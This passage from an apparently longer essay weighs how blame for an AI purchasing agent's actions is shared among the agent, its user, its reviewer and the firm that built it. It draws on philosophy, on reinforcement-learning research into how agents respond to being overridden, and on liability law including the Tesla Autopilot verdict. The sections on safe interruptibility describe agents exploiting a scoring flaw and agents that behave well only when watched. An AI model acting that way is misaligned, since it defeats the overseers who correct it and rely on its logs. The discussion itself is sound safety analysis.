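One study added the system's developer, who had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. The developer's presence lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. In the final study, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user's actions were the same.

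None of these stories includes a monitor that could stop the hacking, so they are better evidence about users than about controllers. Results from other recent research also vary with the setting. Carro and Lagnado cite work from 2025 in which people blamed the system more than the human in driving and everyday collaboration, but blamed the two about equally in healthcare. Findings about cars may therefore not hold for purchasing agents.

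### What people's judgements can show

Experiments like these can help predict whom the public will blame, which matters to a company deciding whether to have a human review its agent's actions. They also show which facts affect people's judgements, such as who chose the crime. When a philosopher appeals to common sense, experiments can show whether most people share the judgement.

Blame ratings can't show that the people who attract blame deserve it. *Rethinking personhood and agency* distinguishes what people attribute to AI systems from what they should attribute, and warns that users may be too quick to shift responsibility onto a system that seems to have made the decision. Some of the ratings also seem inconsistent. The user made the same request whether the story described the AI as one thing or two, so it is hard to see how the user could deserve 50 points of blame in one version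 and 28 in the other.

The scores aren't shares of blame either. In the second car study, people gave the passenger of a fully automated car that killed a pedestrian about 30 points out of 100, although the passenger had no part in driving. They may have done so only because the passenger was nearby, or because they thought that getting into such a car means accepting some of the risk.

The car stories also leave out much of what determines a controller's culpability. In every story the monitor could have prevented the death, and the researchers didn't vary how much warning the monitors had or what they could see. If customers blame a company's reviewer for a bad payment, the company would have to check its own records for how much time the reviewer had and what the screen showed. If the reviewer had seven seconds and the screen didn't show the changed account, the customers are probably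 blaming the wrong person.

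## What the designer answers for

If a reviewer had seven seconds and a screen that left out the changed account, some of the blame people put on the reviewer may belong to the software firm that built the screen, which may also have built the monitor and trained the agent. The agent has a claim against the firm too, since it never chose the training that made it careless. Philosophers have long argued about whether people are excused when someone else designed their characters, and the same question applies to the agent.

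### Plum, Ernie and their makers

Derk Pereboom, who devised the case of Joe and his tax deduction, also devised a series of four cases in which a man named Plum kills a woman named White for selfish reasons. In every case, Plum acts on desires he endorses, and he is generally able to respond to moral reasons. The cases differ in what made him selfish:

1. Neuroscientists manipulate his reasoning as an adult, at the time he decides.
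2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he would one day decide to kill White.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
4. He had an ordinary upbringing, but in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects people to excuse Plum in the first case. He then argues that each case is like the one before it in every way that matters, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. It seems irrelevant, for example, whether the programming happened seconds or decades before the murder. Pereboom is arguing against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* gives the general form of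 such arguments: manipulated people aren't responsible, and determined people don't differ from them in any relevant way, so determined people aren't responsible either.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument has the same form but a more powerful manipulator. A goddess named Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the exact state of a deterministic universe and all its laws, so she can work out which fertilised egg would grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles that egg in a woman named Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks carefully, judges that he should act, and does what Diana planned. In an extended version, she plans everything he ever does.

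The purchasing agent resembles Plum in the second case, since its designer shaped its reasoning before it started work. But if these arguments succeed, they excuse everyone in a deterministic world, including the designer and the dishonest manager. To excuse only the agent, one would also have to argue that human choices escape determinism in a way that a program's choices don't.

Compatibilists have two main replies, which the philosopher Michael McKenna calls hard-line and soft-line. The hard-line reply is that Plum and Ernie are responsible. Frankfurt took this view, and saw no paradox in a manipulator creating a morally free agent, because he thought what people are matters more than how they became that way. The soft-line reply is that a manipulated person isn't responsible, but most people have a different kind of history.

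Fischer excuses Plum when neuroscientists take him over as an adult, because the process behind his decision isn't his own. If they instead program him at the start of his life, they give him the only reasoning he has ever had, and Fischer replies that it doesn't follow that this reasoning isn't his. He says the same about Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he supposes that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie with specific intentions about what he will do thirty years later. Those intentions seem irrelevant to whether the grown man is responsible for doing it.

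This gives one way to decide which program counts as an agent's own. A manager who retrains a working agent to pay a fraudster is like the neuroscientists who take over the adult Plum, while the firm that first trained the agent is more like Diana. So Fischer could excuse the retrained agent without excusing every agent that has a designer. It is harder to say when an agent's original training ends. Firms usually train a language model in several stages, each changing the result of the one before, and the model may have had no settled character for the later stages to override.

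### Designed agents as manipulated people

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that even a conscious robot that has emotions and reflects on its values might not be responsible, because of how it came to have these capacities. They grant for the sake of argument that engineers could build such a robot. Many other arguments against holding machines responsible rely on machines lacking something, such as feelings or the ability to suffer, and an engineer can always answer that the next model will have it.

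Hakli and Mäkelä rely on another of Mele's stories. Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who erase Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now loves her long days in the office and approves of her values when she reflects on them. The two women are alike in every relevant way, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think that designed robots are like Beth.

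Beth had values for the brainwashers to erase, whereas a new robot had none, but Mele's account covers both cases. On his view, a value isn't authentically someone's own if they can't shed it and didn't arrange this themselves. If a devil created a person with such values, that person would be compelled to hold them from the start. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that every robot has at least one value of this kind. A robot that learns must have an objective, such as a reward to maximise, or it would have no motive to do anything, including learn. Engineers choose the objective, and the robot can't get rid of it. Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with an imagined soldier's son who takes on his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later rejects those values and campaigns for peace.

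But people can't shed all their values either. Nobody chooses to want food or company, and most people couldn't stop wanting them. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of determination matters, and that engineering is the wrong kind. Yet they also accept Mele's view that a value can be compelled without another agent compelling it, which makes it hard to see why evolution doesn't compel some human values.

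Their argument also applies less well to an agent built on a language model than to a robot with a built-in objective. The designer uses a reward during training, but the finished agent has only the habits that training produced. A single line of instructions may remove some of those habits, while others may be impossible for the agent to drop, so an investigator would have to check the particular habit that led to the payment.

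In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Popa argues that AI systems may identify and pursue goals, but can't be morally responsible because they depend on human goals and values built into their design. Dependence alone seems too weak to show this, since an employee also pursues goals that someone else set and can still be responsible for pursuing them carelessly. The stronger reason to treat the two differently is that an employee could refuse the job or quit.

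### Whose action explains the payment

Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, argues against Hakli and Mäkelä that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. The theories differ in how difficult such an agent would be to build. On the hard-line view, an agent needs only the right capacities, even if it was designed to have them. Someone who takes the soft line must find a way to design the agent without manipulating it.

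Gudmunsen's earlier *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023) shows how strict that second requirement could be. It starts from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias's proposal that an action's causal source is, roughly, the factor whose presence or absence most reliably matches the action's across a wide range of circumstances. People are usually the causal source of what they do. But if circumstances had been different, Diana would have built Ernie differently to get the same result, so her choice explains his action better than his own deliberation does. Gudmunsen concludes that nobody is responsible for an action whose causal source is *another agent's* action.

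The restriction to agents has an odd consequence. Suppose an electrical storm, rather than a team of brainwashers, gives Beth all of Ann's values. Gudmunsen accepts that this Beth could be responsible for how she then lives, although she had no more say in the change than if brainwashers had caused it. Mele disagrees, and many people would probably agree with him.

Gudmunsen thinks that, by this test, no existing AI system is responsible for its actions, because the designer's choices cause nearly everything it does. The best hope for a responsible machine would be to let it evolve, so that nobody's choices explained its behaviour so well.

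That verdict is convincing for behaviour the designer intended. If a firm wants its agent to pay invoices on time and the first version pays late, the firm will adjust the training until it pays on time, so the firm's choice is reliably connected to the result. But suppose the agent has also picked up a habit of skipping checks near a deadline, which nobody wanted or noticed. A small change in the training data might have removed the habit without the firm knowing. The firm helped cause the habit, but its choices aren't connected to the skipped checks as reliably as the test requires. Gudmunsen holds that even unintended details trace back to the act of design. They do, but the details of a child's upbringing also trace back to the parents, and that doesn't make the parents the causal source of everything the child does.

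Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, allows a similar exception. He treats design as a form of covert manipulation that excuses the machine, but accepts that a sufficiently weak or abstract design might leave it enough freedom to be responsible. He also compares machines with companies, which people also create for a purpose. The excuse doesn't apply to a company, because it makes its choices through human members who can choose freely. If so, the software firm can be responsible as a firm even where its agent can't. Hakli and Mäkelä are more doubtful about groups and would hold the individual members responsible, so on either view responsibility stays with people.

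The fact that an agent was designed therefore seems like a weak excuse for what it does. The excuse becomes strong when someone intended that specific behaviour and left the agent unable to respond to reasons against it, which is close to forcing it to act that way.

### The point of blaming a machine

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether blaming an AI agent is useful, which is a separate question from whether the agent deserves blame. They consider systems that are agents in a minimal sense, in that they act on their surroundings using something like beliefs and goals. They argue that blaming such systems serves enough of blame's ordinary purposes to give people a reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh that reason.

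They exclude retribution as a purpose at the start because it requires harming the guilty, and they doubt that harming wrongdoers is good in itself. They also doubt that blame could harm current or near-future AI systems, since these probably have no painful experiences and no desires that criticism would frustrate.

Blaming a machine can still serve other purposes. If engineers build a system to learn from blame, blame can improve its conduct, and a machine is less likely than a person to respond by blaming someone else. When a self-driving car puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety, pedestrians can blame the car to protest against that priority, show that they care about one another's safety and start a discussion about what cars should do. Blame can do this even if the car doesn't understand it, and people condemn slaveholders who died long ago for much the same reasons.

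Blame can also be a way of managing a relationship. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that works as a butler. Its owners expect it to prioritize the staff plan, but one day it starts prioritizing bargain-hunting, and the household starts quarrelling. The owners stop relying on it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon counts withdrawing trust in response to a broken expectation as a kind of blame, and people already treat companies and charities this way.

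The main objection to extending blame to machines is that they may not deserve it. Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only for a blameworthy agent, and they leave open whether AI systems can be blameworthy. They point out that blaming an innocent person is wrong largely because it hurts the person, and blame probably doesn't hurt a machine. If so, wrongly blaming the purchasing agent does it little harm.

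Blaming the agent could harm other people. If the company's customers direct their anger at the agent, the firm that trained it may escape attention. Altehenger and Menges take this worry seriously and give three replies. First, the reason to blame the agent may be outweighed by the reason to focus on the firm. Second, sometimes nobody else is to blame. Third, sometimes the culprit is out of reach when a victim needs support, and responding immediately to the agent is the only way to show solidarity.

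These replies show that blaming a machine can be harmless and sometimes useful, but not that it achieves more than criticising the machine's conduct and blaming its maker would. A pedestrian who wants safer cars has more to gain from protesting to the manufacturer, which can change every car at once. The owners of the mechanical butler can stop trusting it without thinking it did wrong, as they would stop trusting a faulty clock. So the case for blaming an AI agent is strongest when the agent can take in the criticism and act differently, which is also when it comes closest to deserving the blame.

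### Dividing blame by what the designer specified

If designers and agents can both be responsible, there should be a way to tell which of them answers for a given action. Danks and Kirby (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, use a method from thirteenth- and fourteenth-century theologians, who asked how people designed by an all-knowing God could be responsible for their actions.

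Thinkers such as Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus explained decisions using two faculties. The intellect works out which actions are reasonable, and the will chooses among them. On a rainy day, someone's intellect determines that they should take an umbrella, and their will picks the red one over the blue one. A person is more responsible for a choice the more options the intellect leaves open, and isn't responsible if it leaves only one.

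In Danks and Kirby's analogy, developers supply an AI system's intellect when they choose its learning methods and the responses open to it. Its will is whatever selects among the remaining options. Suppose a self-driving taxi hits someone at a crosswalk. If the developers wrote an explicit rule for crosswalks and the taxi followed it, they are responsible. If the crosswalk had unusual markings, or the taxi had learned something its developers didn't have in mind, the taxi is responsible. Danks and Kirby disagree with each other about what should follow from that.

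The proposal works well for explicit rules. If the firm programmed the purchasing agent always to pay the account on the newest invoice, the agent had nothing to decide and the firm answers for the result. But designers write explicit rules for very little of what a language model does, so under the proposal almost every mistake would be the agent's. A firm could then reduce its responsibility by writing fewer rules. For example, it could delete a rule about changed accounts and leave the agent to decide what to do.

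A designer's responsibility depends more on what they could have foreseen than on what they wrote. A firm that saw its agent skip checks in testing and released it anyway is to blame for that behavior, even though the firm never specified it. But a firm may not be to blame at all if it wrote a sensible rule and the rule failed in circumstances nobody could have expected. Danks and Kirby's distinction still helps as evidence of what was foreseeable, since a designer can hardly claim to be surprised when an agent follows a written rule.

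### Whether one party's blame reduces the other's

The medieval proposal treats responsibility as something to divide, so that the designer has less when the agent has more. Firms have an obvious interest in this view. But Frankfurt distinguished being *fully* responsible from being *solely* responsible in his 1971 essay. If someone deliberately turns another person into an addict, and the addict is glad to be one, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, although neither is solely responsible.

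One can test this by changing one party and keeping the other the same. Suppose two firms release identical purchasing agents, and each agent skips the same check and pays the same fraudster. One firm had seen its agent skip the check in testing and ignored it, while the other had tested thoroughly and found nothing. The first firm is more to blame, but the agents are identical, so there is no reason to judge them differently. Now suppose one negligent firm releases two copies of its agent. One copy pays on a forgery full of warning signs, and the other pays on a nearly perfect one. The first copy made the worse decision, but the firm was equally negligent in both cases.

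The designer's blame and the agent's blame can vary independently, then, and sometimes neither is to blame, as when a careful firm's agent makes a reasonable decision and still loses the money. The designer's conduct reduces the agent's blame only when it removes something the agent needed to be responsible. Training that leaves the agent unable to respond to evidence of fraud removes control, and a design that hides the supplier's phone number removes a way of finding out about the fraud. The agent has an excuse in these cases because a condition of responsibility is missing, and it would have the same excuse if the fault had been accidental.

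Gudmunsen's causal-source test does make designer and agent compete for responsibility, since an action usually has only one source, though two factors that explain an action equally well can share it. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (2025) instead treats responsibility as a role within a system of people and machines, rather than as a trait of an individual. In the purchasing case, the agent's role might be to check changed accounts and the firm's to test whether it does, and either could fail regardless of what the other did. Roles can be useful for organising work, but giving an agent a role doesn't make it blameworthy when it fails. If *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) is right that people and robots can't together form a morally responsible joint agent, then they also can't all escape responsibility by blaming the system as a whole.

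Compensation is the exception, since it is a fixed sum.

### What an agent learns from an override

A designer also decides how an agent learns, which can affect its choice-profile in ways that are easy to miss. Designers often let a person or a monitor override an agent during training to prevent accidents. Whether the agent learns from being stopped depends on the learning rule, the procedure that turns its experience into a policy.

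Langlois and Everitt call the policy π, which determines what the agent selects, its *virtual policy*. The actions that take effect follow the *empirical policy*, written π̇:

π̇(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s)

The right-hand side is the probability of execution introduced earlier. The usual goals of reinforcement learning all lead to the same best policies when there are no overrides, but to different ones when there are.

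Suppose a designer trains a purchasing agent to order supplies and rewards it for speed but forgets about cost. The agent first picks a supplier. The local supplier offers express delivery, worth 10 points, or standard delivery, worth 4. The online supplier offers only one delivery option, worth 3. During training, a manager who thinks express delivery is too expensive cancels nine in ten express orders, and a cancelled order earns no points. If the agent chooses the local supplier and proposes express delivery, it earns an average of 0.1 × 10, or 1 point.

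**Q-learning.** This rule keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in total if action a is executed in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (The example ignores γ.) The override drops out of this calculation for two reasons. When the manager cancels an express order, the agent records a score of 0 for *cancelling*, because that was the executed action, and its estimate for express delivery stays at 10. And when it estimates the value of going to the local supplier, it assumes that it will get the best action there, whether or not the manager would allow it. It therefore chooses the local supplier, proposes express delivery and keeps having its orders cancelled.

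Langlois and Everitt prove that this happens in general. P_A does not appear in the equation that Q-learning solves, so the solution is the policy that would be best if there were no overrides. The proof requires that every action be executed repeatedly in every state during training. If the manager had cancelled every express order, the agent would never have learned what express delivery was worth.

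**Sarsa.** This rule looks ahead to one particular next action instead of the best one:

reward + γ × Q(s′, a′)

With overrides, a′ could be either the action the agent would select next or the one that would be executed. Langlois and Everitt call these versions virtual and empirical Sarsa. In virtual Sarsa, a′ comes from π. As training goes on, the agent comes to select the action it rates highest, so it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. In empirical Sarsa, a′ comes from P_A. The agent learns that the local supplier yields only 1 point on average, so it chooses the online supplier, which yields 3. But if it found itself at the local supplier anyway, it would still propose express delivery, because it still rates express delivery at 10 points when executed. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. In some environments it has no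 stable solution.

**Direct reward maximisation.** Methods of this kind try out whole policies and keep those that earn the most:

π = argmax E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π]

Evolution strategies, for example, repeatedly vary a policy and favour the variants that score well. They score each policy with the manager in place, so the score includes the effects of any overrides. The best policy here is to choose the local supplier and propose standard delivery, which earns 4 points.

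| Learning rule | Supplier it chooses | What it would propose at the local supplier | Average points with the manager in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Local | Express | 1 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Local | Express | 1 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Online | Express | 3 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Local | Standard | 4 |

All four agents had the same reward and the same manager, and the differences in their choice-profiles come entirely from the learning rule.

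### Safe interruptibility and its costs

This research goes back to Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruptibility, which aimed at agents whose learning isn't distorted when people interrupt them. As Langlois and Everitt summarise it, Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning and a modified "Safe Sarsa" ignore interruptions, while ordinary Sarsa doesn't. Langlois and Everitt extended the result to almost any change to an agent's actions, including changes that depend on its whole policy. They also corrected a later guess that the difference lay in whether a rule learns about the policy the agent is currently following, since Virtual Sarsa does this and still ignores overrides.

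One reason to want an agent that learns nothing from being stopped is that its supervisor may not be there after training. If a supervisor keeps a self-driving car from leaving the road during training, for example, the car shouldn't learn to count on being rescued. A more serious reason is that some learning rules, unlike Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, reward an agent for avoiding oversight.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, an agent could earn 2 points by completing a task honestly or 3 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. If a supervisor caught it intending to exploit the flaw, the supervisor made it abort, and it lost 3 points. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa produced agents that kept trying to exploit the flaw and getting caught. These agents scored badly, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best they tested, because anyone watching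 could see that something was wrong with the reward.

Ignoring changes to the agent's actions also does harm in other situations. In another experiment, an agent crossing a small grid could drink whisky on the way for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Agents trained with Q-learning or virtual Sarsa learned to drink it, because those methods ignored its effect on later actions. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa or an evolution strategy learned to avoid it. No learning rule ignored a supervisor's overrides while taking account of damage to the agent, because the model treats both as changes to the agent's actions.

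A designer can get around this in some cases by changing what the agent records. If the agent in the delivery example records the action it *proposed*, cancellation becomes a possible outcome of proposing express delivery. Q-learning would then value that proposal at 1 and standard delivery at 4, so the agent would learn to propose standard delivery instead of express. This works only when the override depends on what the agent would do in its present situation, and not on the rest of its policy.

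These are early results from very small simulated worlds. The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every action in every state, which no language model could do. Designers often train language models by making outputs more likely when they lead to a high score. That seems closer to direct reward maximisation than to Q-learning, but Langlois and Everitt didn't test this kind of training. Their work gives the designer of a modern agent a reason to check how overrides affect training, but it doesn't show what the effect will be.

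### What the learning rule adds to the designer's responsibility

No learning rule in the table is a mistake in itself, but a designer is at fault if they knew or should have known that the rule they chose doesn't suit the way people will use the agent.

Suppose a firm trains a purchasing agent by Q-learning, with a reward for speed that encourages careless payments. A supervisor blocks most of these payments in training, and the firm tells its customers that the agent "learned under close supervision". The agent still proposes as many harmful payments as it would have without the supervisor, and if a customer removes the monitor, all of them go through. The firm couldn't have foreseen any particular payment, but it could have foreseen that the agent would keep proposing bad payments once nothing blocked them, and that is specific enough to trace blame to the firm's earlier choice.

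Direct reward maximisation favours whatever behaviour earns the most under the overrides used in training. If an agent trained this way proposes no harmful payments while the monitor is running, its clean log is equally consistent with agent X, which behaves well with or without the monitor, and agent Z, which behaves well only when watched. A firm would therefore be mistaken to take the log as proof of good habits. A firm that chose the training rule has reason to know this, and to test the agent in conditions unlike those of its training.

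For a simple check, the firm can train one copy of the agent with overrides and another without, then compare what the two propose on the same invoices. If their proposals match, the agent learned nothing from the overrides, and the monitor has to stay. If they differ, the firm needs to find out what the first copy learned. Training a large model twice may cost too much, but testing a smaller version would still give some warning. A firm that does none of this has little excuse for its ignorance, particularly since Orseau and Armstrong raised the problem in 2016.

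The firm has this responsibility whether or not the agent can be blamed, but it isn't answerable for everything that happens later. If the firm warns the company that the agent is safe only with the monitor running, and the finance manager switches the monitor off to save money, the manager, not the firm, is to blame for the payments that follow. If the firm knew the agent was unsafe without the monitor and said nothing, it has no excuse, while a manager who switched the monitor off after a year of clean bank statements has a fairly good one.

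## How the law divides liability between user, controller and maker

A court can't order the purchasing agent to pay damages, even if a philosopher could assign it some of the blame. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can be a defendant, and current law doesn't give AI systems that status. Any share of the loss that the agent might deserve to bear therefore falls on the manager, the company, the software firm or whoever suffered the loss.

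Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and made the airline compensate Moffatt, because a company is responsible for everything on its website.

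Many liability rules depend on who had control, but lawmakers and judges have meant quite different things by "control."

### A driver who overrode his car

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car, and its cruise control kept to 45 miles per hour on that road. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him about them or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend,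 Dillon Angulo.

In this case the human was the controller. McGee overrode the car's speed but left the steering to the car, so the driving was partly his action and partly the car's. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also switched off the emergency brakes.

Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and McGee settled their separate claim against him for an undisclosed sum (Marquette University Law School, *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*). Tesla argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control wouldn't brake while he was overriding it. Tesla (2025) later argued that any other car would also have kept going, since McGee had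 his foot on the accelerator.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design had encouraged McGee to look away. They pointed to three faults:

- Drivers could use Autopilot on roads like this one, although the manual said its steering was only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car judged a driver's attention by the hands on the wheel and had no camera to check where the driver was looking.
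- It didn't brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane.

McGee's record supported the second complaint. In three months, Autopilot had shut itself off 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. After each "strikeout", he could get it back by putting the car in park and then in drive. He had one strikeout earlier on the trip that ended in the crash. Tesla had recorded his misuse but not significantly restricted him.

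Causation was the weak point in the plaintiffs' case. Their experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Judge Beth Bloom still let the case go to a jury. Under Florida law, a defect must be a substantial cause of the injury, but it needn't be the only or main one. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom reasoned that a juror might see him as a captain who knew he was in charge but trusted his copilot to step in.

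The strikeouts (forced shut-offs of Autopilot) seem the most persuasive part of the plaintiffs' case. Nobody can know what McGee would have done in an ordinary car, but Tesla had records showing that McGee himself stopped paying attention when Autopilot was on. One expert suggested disabling the automatic steering for a week after three strikeouts. McGee had 23 in three months, so under that rule he would probably have spent much of that time steering for himself.

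### Two-thirds to the driver, one-third to the maker

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the full awards were $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own percentage, so Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

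| Award | Full amount | McGee's 67% | Tesla's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benavides's parents | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | none | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

Unlike Beckers's degrees of responsibility, these percentages have to add up to 100, because they divide a fixed sum. They don't apply to the punitive damages, which depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, so Tesla owes far more than the driver's notional share even though the jury found him twice as responsible for the crash.

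The jury held McGee responsible but didn't treat him as a mere moral crumple zone. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, a different jury had cleared Tesla altogether. The driver in that case had been drinking and was a plaintiff, whereas Benavides and Angulo were bystanders.

In February, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Bloom had refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict will discourage companies from adding safety features. The brief also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. That is a fair objection to requiring such braking, but it doesn't apply to a longer lockout for drivers who keep ignoring the road.

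The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of fault. Tesla argues that Florida allows them against a manufacturer only for recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a Florida appeals court rejected them earlier in 2025 on nearly identical evidence. Florida's attorney general also asked the Eleventh Circuit to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would cut them to about $128 million.

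In September, the plaintiffs were reported to have replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, so the division of fault isn't yet final (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

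### No share for the machine

Tesla could subtract McGee's 67% because he was a person to whom the jury could assign fault. If a company could do the same with its AI system, and a jury assigned the system 40% of the fault, the victim would lose that part of the compensation because the system has no money.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or show that another person or organisation was at fault.

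Under AB 316, the software firm in the invoice case couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent decided on its own to skip the phone call. It could still argue that the company had ignored a warning and switched off the monitor. The law doesn't make every developer or user liable for whatever an AI system does, so the company would still have to prove its claim, for example by showing that the firm was careless in testing the agent.

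### Control that outlasts the sale

Under the EU's 1985 rules on defective products, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That made sense for a ladder, but a software firm can keep changing its product after selling it, even every week. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries have until that date to write it into national law.

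Under the revised Directive, a product remains within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. The old defence then fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. A firm that could fix a dangerous agent but never does is therefore in much the same position as a reviewer who lets through a bad payment they could have blocked.

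If a manufacturer supplies a safety update and the customer doesn't install it, the manufacturer isn't liable for the missing update. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer.

Unlike Florida law, the Directive also makes a manufacturer liable to an injured person for the full compensation even when a third party helped cause the harm. If the Directive had applied to the Key Largo crash and a court had found the car defective, the bystanders could have claimed their whole compensation from Tesla, which would then have had to pursue McGee for his part. On the jury's figures, Tesla would initially have owed $129 million instead of $42.6 million, though European courts usually award much smaller sums. This rule protects victims better because the manufacturer bears the risk that a careless user can't pay.

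None of this would help the company recover the $4,800. The Directive compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. It doesn't cover a company's purely financial loss. The company would have to rely mainly on its contract with the software firm, which may well limit the firm's liability.

### Asking a person to take over

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has a rule for people who supervise a machine. It defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control a vehicle but isn't controlling it while an authorised self-driving feature is on. That person generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that each vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for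 its driving.

The immunity can end with a handover request, which the Act calls a transition demand. The vehicle signals the user to take control within a set period. It must give the user enough time to prepare and keep driving safely in the meantime. After that period, the user is responsible as a driver, even if they ignored the request. Throughout the journey, the user also keeps a driver's other duties, such as making sure the vehicle is insured.

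McGee would not have qualified, because Autopilot required its driver to watch the road, ready to intervene at once. Under the Act, a vehicle that needs this does not count as driving itself. McGee was also controlling the speed himself.

This rule is fairer to a controller than expecting constant vigilance, because the controller has to act only after a clear warning and with enough time to respond. Under a similar rule for purchasing agents, a reviewer could be at fault for missing a bad payment only if the agent had stopped and asked for a decision. Stripe gives a business's program two seconds to answer, which would be far too short for a person.

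The immunity covers criminal offences but not compensation. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer pays the victims of a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The user-in-charge rules were not in force when the 2024 Act became law, and the government aims to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

### The duty to make oversight possible

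The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be aware that people tend to trust automated systems too much. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

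These duties match most of the conditions that make a controller culpable. The provider must supply the information and a working stop button, and the user's organisation must supply the authority. Neither article explicitly lists time, but an overseer with seven seconds for each decision hardly has the necessary support.

The duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws cover, such as lifts. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an agent that did nothing else would probably never fall under these articles.

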